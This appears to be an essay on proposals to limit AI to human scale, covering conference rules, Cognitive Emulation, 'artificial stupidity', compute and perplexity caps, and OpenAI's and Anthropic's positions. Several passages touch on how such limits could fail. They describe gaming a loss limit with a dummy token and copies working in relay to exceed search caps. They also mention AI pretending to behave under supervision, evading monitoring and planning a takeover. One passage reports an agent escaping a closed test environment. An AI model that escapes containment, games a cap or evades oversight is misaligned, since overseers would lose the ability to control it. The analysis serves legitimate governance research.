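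Researchers in theoretical computer science have begun to test authors' understanding separately. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee for the 2027 meeting of STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, writes that AI tools now let people solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or why anyone studies it. The committee worries that such authors won't be able to answer basic questions about their own papers. It limited each author to five submissions. STOC drew about 800 submissions in each of the past two years, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, but the conference's public list has 1,665.

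The committee allows authors and reviewers to use language models, and expects the models to help reviewers check whether results are correct. For understanding, its *Author Video Instructions* require each paper to have a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author, visible on screen, explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. Under this rule, a correct proof that no author can explain is not enough for a conference whose purpose is partly that people learn from one another.

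Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Bill Gasarch, thinks the video will check that at least one author understands the paper and discourage people from generating papers with a few prompts. He also worries, in *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), that it will disadvantage authors who aren't native speakers of English. The video is also a fairly weak test, because an author could learn a script written by a language model, and nobody asks questions during a recording. In the experiment with the made-up chemistry, people had to apply the rule to new cases, which is harder to fake. A similar test for mathematicians would be to ask what happens to their proof if one of its assumptions fails.

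Formal proofs could also become better material for learning. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) believe that a well-coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean could greatly expand what mathematicians can explore. They object to calls to formalise everything as fast as possible because they think rushing would more likely do lasting damage.

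## Proposals to build or require human-scale AI

STOC's new rules limit what authors may submit but not the AI tools they use. Other people have proposed limiting the AI systems themselves. Some want people to be able to follow the systems' work, while others want to keep AI from becoming much more powerful than people, or to slow its progress until safety methods catch up. A limit that serves one of these purposes may not serve another. For example, Quinlan's decision tree was a weak system that a chess master could not read, while one of the most powerful models so far produced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture that an ordinary proof checker could verify.

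### Systems that reason as people do

Cognitive Emulation is the proposal closest to Michie's human window. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI company in London, put it forward in 2023. They want to limit the kind of reasoning a system does, not the amount. A chess system of this kind would choose good moves for the same reasons a good human player does. Developers would build the system from parts, each doing a step that a person could do and follow. If they needed an opaque part, such as a language model, they would give it a small task and keep track of what it could do.

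In a bank's loan program built this way, one part might read the applicant's income, another work out the monthly repayments, and a third check both against the bank's rule. A clerk could anticipate most decisions by applying the rule, verify any decision by checking each part's output, and learn the method from the program. Leahy and Alfour also expect a benefit from keeping AI near human ability, because people have long experience of managing other people. They set no numerical limit, and developers would have to hold themselves to the standard.

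This can fail, as it did in the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, where the tone of a readable summary revealed the applicant's nationality. Dividing a task into steps makes it checkable only if the text passed between the steps carries no information that readers miss. The loss of capability is also a serious objection. Nobody knows how to break many skills into steps a person can follow. People can't explain how they recognise a face, for example. Leahy and Alfour accept that their systems would be weaker than the strongest opaque ones, but competitors need not accept the same limits.

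The 2023 essay describes an aim but presents no working system or experiment on people. In late 2024, Conjecture published a plan with much the same aim, called "cognitive software", in which engineers would build AI from parts they can inspect and debug. Leahy and Alfour have campaigned for governments to restrict the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The leading companies still train large neural networks whose reasoning nobody designed.

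### Artificial stupidity

In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) propose deliberately limiting artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most kinds of intellectual work. Designers would hold its abilities at or below those of an average person so that people would not lose control of it. Video-game designers use a similar handicap when they make computer opponents miss their first shot, as they often do, to give the player time to react. The proposal is meant to limit the AGI's power, and checking plays only a small part in it.

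They consider a limit on each of the resources that thinking uses:

- **Storage:** They call anything over 10 gigabytes unsafe. The compressed text of English Wikipedia took up about 12, and a system that held it would have direct access to a large share of human knowledge. They would prefer far less, perhaps the ten million bits that Alan Turing once suggested might be enough to imitate a person in conversation.
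- **Working memory:** The system could hold two or three pointers at a time, each to one item in its long-term memory, because people can keep only a few things in mind.
- **Processing:** The designers would add delays. A complex image would take a tenth of a second, as it does for people. A decision would take time in proportion to the information in the choice, so choosing among 16 equally likely options (4 bits) would take twice as long as choosing among 4 (2 bits).
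- **Clock speed:** They reject the obvious cap. Brain rhythms run at around ten cycles a second and processors at billions, but the brain does far more in parallel, so an ordinary processor slowed to ten cycles could hardly think in real time. They suggest measuring the brain better or building computers that resemble it.
- **Operations per second:** They cite an estimate of at most 10¹⁷ for the brain. A cap at that figure would not be enough, because evolution did not necessarily find the most efficient methods, and a better-designed system could do more with the same number of operations.

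The storage limit is the most definite, and it would have allowed several systems that people have found hard to check. At ten bytes per position, Thompson's table for the queen-against-rook ending would take about 40 megabytes. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to play chess without search has 270 million parameters, or about 1.1 gigabytes at four bytes each, so nine copies would fit within the limit.

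Trazzi and Yampolskiy also recommend giving the system human biases. One is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a plan will take, which they expect would stop the system from successfully planning a takeover. Another is the spotlight effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others are watching them, which might make the system behave the same with and without supervision. They warn that biases can also cause irrational behaviour. Some could do harm in the cases they are meant for. The planning fallacy might lead a system to attempt a takeover that a better planner would have judged hopeless, and confirmation bias would strengthen whatever the system already believed about whether helping people is good.

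A system with people's biases might be easier to predict but no easier to verify, like the programs trained on human chess games. The proposal's most useful feature for checking is a log of which processes ran, when, and how much computing power each used. The system could not erase the log, so supervisors could search it for signs that the system was only pretending to behave.

A limit on hardware fails if the system can buy computing power online or rewrite its own code. Trazzi and Yampolskiy would forbid the system to change its code, perhaps by encrypting the code, and they argue that a system with human-level intelligence could not persuade people to lift the ban. But people of ordinary intelligence often persuade others to break security rules. Trazzi and Yampolskiy concede that the ban may be very hard to enforce, that a system under such heavy constraints may not reach general intelligence,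 and that nobody could turn the design into a safe superintelligence. In *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020), Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy later described artificial stupidity as one of two rival long-term approaches to AI safety.

### Ability as a function of computation

A designer who caps computation needs to know what a system could still do under the cap. In 2020, in a research agenda on preventing human extinction, the AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger suggested looking for ways to bound an AI's abilities as a function of its computation. They posed this as a theoretical question and did not propose a regulator or a specific limit. An answer would let people predict, without reading a system's program, what the system cannot do.

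Computer scientists have such bounds for a few simple tasks. Suppose a program sorts a list of five different numbers by comparing two at a time. Each comparison has two possible results, so six comparisons can produce at most 2⁶ = 64 combinations of results. But five numbers can come in 120 orders, so some orders must produce the same results, and the program cannot distinguish them. Therefore, no program limited to six comparisons can sort every such list.

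For most tasks that matter, nobody has a proof of this kind. Theorists rely instead on conjectures, which can turn out to be false, as the exponential time hypothesis did. A bound would also have to allow for skill that training has already stored in the weights. Maia-3 uses the same computation whether it plays like a beginner or a master, so a bound that counted only computation per move would have to assume that it plays like a master. Such a bound could still be useful as a worst case, but a developer who relied on it might have to accept a very tight cap.

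### Ceilings on training and running computation

Governments can cap computation without such a theory if they set the cap low enough to prevent the systems they fear. In 2025 the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed doing this to prevent AGI and superintelligence while allowing less powerful AI tools. One example of how it could work limits training to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations and a running system to 10²⁰ operations a second. The US executive branch would first ask companies to stop any new training run that might exceed the limit. The request would cover companies that are based in the United States, do business there, or use chips made there.

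Aguirre's caps are meant to limit power, and they are far above human scale. The limit on running a system is a thousand times the highest estimate for the brain that Trazzi and Yampolskiy cite. A system under that limit could plan much further ahead than any person, and the caps don't require that anyone can follow its reasoning. The caps might still preserve people's ability to check AI by keeping out the systems that are hardest to monitor.

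The effect of Aguirre's cap depends on which computation counts toward it. Developers often train a small model on the output of a larger one, which is called distillation. Under Aguirre's rules, the small model's total includes the computation used to train the larger one, so a developer can't get around the cap by distilling a model that exceeds it. But if people choose one of several trained models and discard the rest, the discarded models don't count. A developer could therefore train 100 models just below the limit and have people pick the best, which is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models.

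Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, objects more generally to rules based on the scale of training. Many governments have assumed that more capable AI requires larger training runs, while companies increasingly get better results by letting a finished model reason for longer. Aguirre's second cap only partly addresses this objection, because it limits how fast a running system can compute but not how much it can compute in total. A system running at the maximum speed would take 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days, to perform as many operations as the training limit allows, and could then continue.

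A fixed ceiling also becomes less restrictive each year, so a regulator would have to keep lowering it and monitoring ever smaller computers. In *Governance of superintelligence*, an earlier OpenAI post, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever gave the falling cost of building superintelligence as one reason stopping it would require something like global surveillance, and they doubted that even this would work. Aguirre's approach relies instead on controlling advanced chips, which few companies can make. This is a reasonable answer as long as dangerous systems need large numbers of these chips.

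### Limits relative to people

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, have since proposed limits too. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, argues that AI should increase what people can do and leave them in control. It gives this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarises the proposal's two principles: companies would agree on limits that can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

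The proposal mainly aims to limit power and set the pace of progress, but its first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. If people can't check a system, that becomes a reason not to build a stronger one. Altman and Brockman want the rules to be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and they say the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

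Constantin points out that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education researcher Stephen Downes considers the proposal an elaborate way of setting no limits at all (Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*). A limit that rises with human ability is also ambiguous, because human ability could include what people can do with AI's help. If it does, each better model raises the limit for the next. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, had already listed outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies as possible enforcers in *An Alien Mind*, but did not choose among them.

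### How perplexity works

The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads the text one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ the probability for the second, and so on up to N tokens, then

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

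Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16. The product is 1/256, its fourth root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal of that, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

Perplexity also measures how far the model could compress the text. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit to record, one with probability 1/4 takes two, and one with probability 1/16 takes four. The four tokens take 1 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 8 bits, an average of two each, which is the base-2 logarithm of their perplexity, 4. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Pachocki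 (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most other techniques only make use of the intelligence that comes from this stage, so progress in prediction is the thing to track.

He also published OpenAI's own figures. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms averaged over tokens, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. But thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Companies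 would therefore find it hard to set a limit just below the score at which a dangerous ability appears.

A limit on perplexity might restrict what a model can do without visible reasoning, while still letting it reason at length in text that people can read. Pachocki reports that as pretraining improves, models become much more capable even without writing out their reasoning, which is one reason monitoring that reasoning is becoming less reliable. Overfeed.news adds that writing a chain of thought does not lower a model's perplexity. A limit on opaque serial depth would restrict unseen reasoning more directly, and nobody has shown how much unseen reasoning goes with a given perplexity.

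A perplexity limit also has an advantage over a cap on computation. A researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, said in a personal capacity that much of the recent acceleration comes from using computation more efficiently. If a company learns to train the same model with a tenth of the computation, a computation cap lets it train a much better model, but a perplexity limit stops it at the same score as before.

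### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied to Altman and Brockman's post four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's, but found three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

The loss does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, where it practises solving problems and writing code. Kaplan illustrates this with OpenAI's models. The scores below combine many tests of ability and come from 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

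| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower (better) than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Capability can keep rising for years while loss barely changes. According to thezvi's reading of OpenAI's graph, pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and longer reasoning. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of that progress.

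The loss is also easy to game. 凤凰网科技 reports Kaplan's point that a company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is no weaker, at almost no cost. As a crude example, it could add a meaningless token to the vocabulary and have the model always give it half the probability. This would halve every real token's probability and raise the loss by log 2, or 0.69, which is three times the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and the model that produced groundbreaking mathematics. When using the model, the company would ignore the extra token and recover the original predictions. An auditor would catch this trick, but subtler ones would be harder to find.

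Even honestly reported scores may not be comparable. Suppose two models give the same text the same probability, but one divides it into 80 tokens and the other into 100. If the total loss is 80, the first scores 1.0 per token and the second 0.8. Dividing by the number of characters would remove this difference, but the companies would still have to agree on which text to use. For now, thezvi would settle for comparing models from the same company.

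The third drawback Kaplan raises is that companies under the limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of reinforcement learning tasks contributed to recent incidents. The reward hacking experiments support Kaplan's concern, since their models learned the hacks through reinforcement learning. Lorica adds that companies could use the wait to find better training methods for when the limit loosens.

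OpenAI's side has a partial answer, because Kaplan describes the proposed limits as based on loss and other measurements. He and Pachocki disagree less about whether to measure loss than about how much to rely on it. Kaplan would also track the model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring directly affects whether people can check the model, and a company could hardly increase that ability through more reinforcement learning and still stay under the limit.

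### Why no single cap matches human ability

A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any person using very little computation, but training models to write as well as people took an enormous amount. A cap on computation set for one of these tasks would therefore be far too loose or far too tight for the other. Pachocki writes that machine intelligence is not directly comparable to human intelligence, and that an AI only has to exceed people at enough things, not necessarily at everything, to become very useful or very dangerous.

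A cap on a model's average ability can miss the ability that most needs limiting. Suppose a model is twice as good as a skilled person at breaking into computers and half as good at negotiating and at managing a project. Its average is exactly human, so the cap would allow it. If a company instead capped every ability at human level, it would have to make the model worse at arithmetic, and the model would be much less useful. For this reason Trazzi and Yampolskiy set handicaps task by task. But they also argue that a complete list of human limits would be as hard to produce as a machine that can pass for a person in any conversation, since both require knowing how people would answer every question. Human ability also changes, because people improve with practice, as the four-in-a-row players did.

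Regulators could limit only the abilities they fear, such as evading monitors, rather than hold AI to a general human level. This takes far fewer measurements, and Kaplan's additions to the loss are a step toward it. However, it misses any dangerous ability that nobody thought to measure, while a quantilizer's guarantee would in principle cover those abilities too.

### Many capped copies

Capping each AI system does not limit what many systems can do together. Trazzi and Yampolskiy borrow the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a collective superintelligence, in which many smaller minds together far outperform any one of them, but they propose no limit that would prevent it.

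Some tasks need only repeated attempts. If a capped model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 independent copies will solve it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This works if someone can recognise the right answer, as with a formal proof. Otherwise, a scoring program has to choose the answer, with the same risks as in best-of-n sampling. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so 300 of them may be equivalent to far fewer independent attempts.

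Copies can also exceed a cap on search depth by working in relay. Suppose each copy may search only five ply, and its policy network narrows every turn to two plausible moves. The first copy reaches 2⁵ = 32 positions. Another 32 copies each start from one of these and search five ply further. Together, the 33 copies search ten ply, although none breaks the limit. A person could follow any one of the searches but would have to combine all 33 to see why the team chose its move.

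Regulators could count the total computation of all copies working together, but they would have to decide which copies belong to the same team, and a developer could spread the copies across several companies. A limit on perplexity does not help, because a thousand copies of a model have the same perplexity as one. Leahy and Alfour appeal to experience with people, which gives some reason for hope because companies and governments are also groups that can do more than any member. People keep such groups in check partly through accounts, minutes and audits, which take about as long to read as to write. But thousands of copies of a model could produce such records much faster than people could read them.
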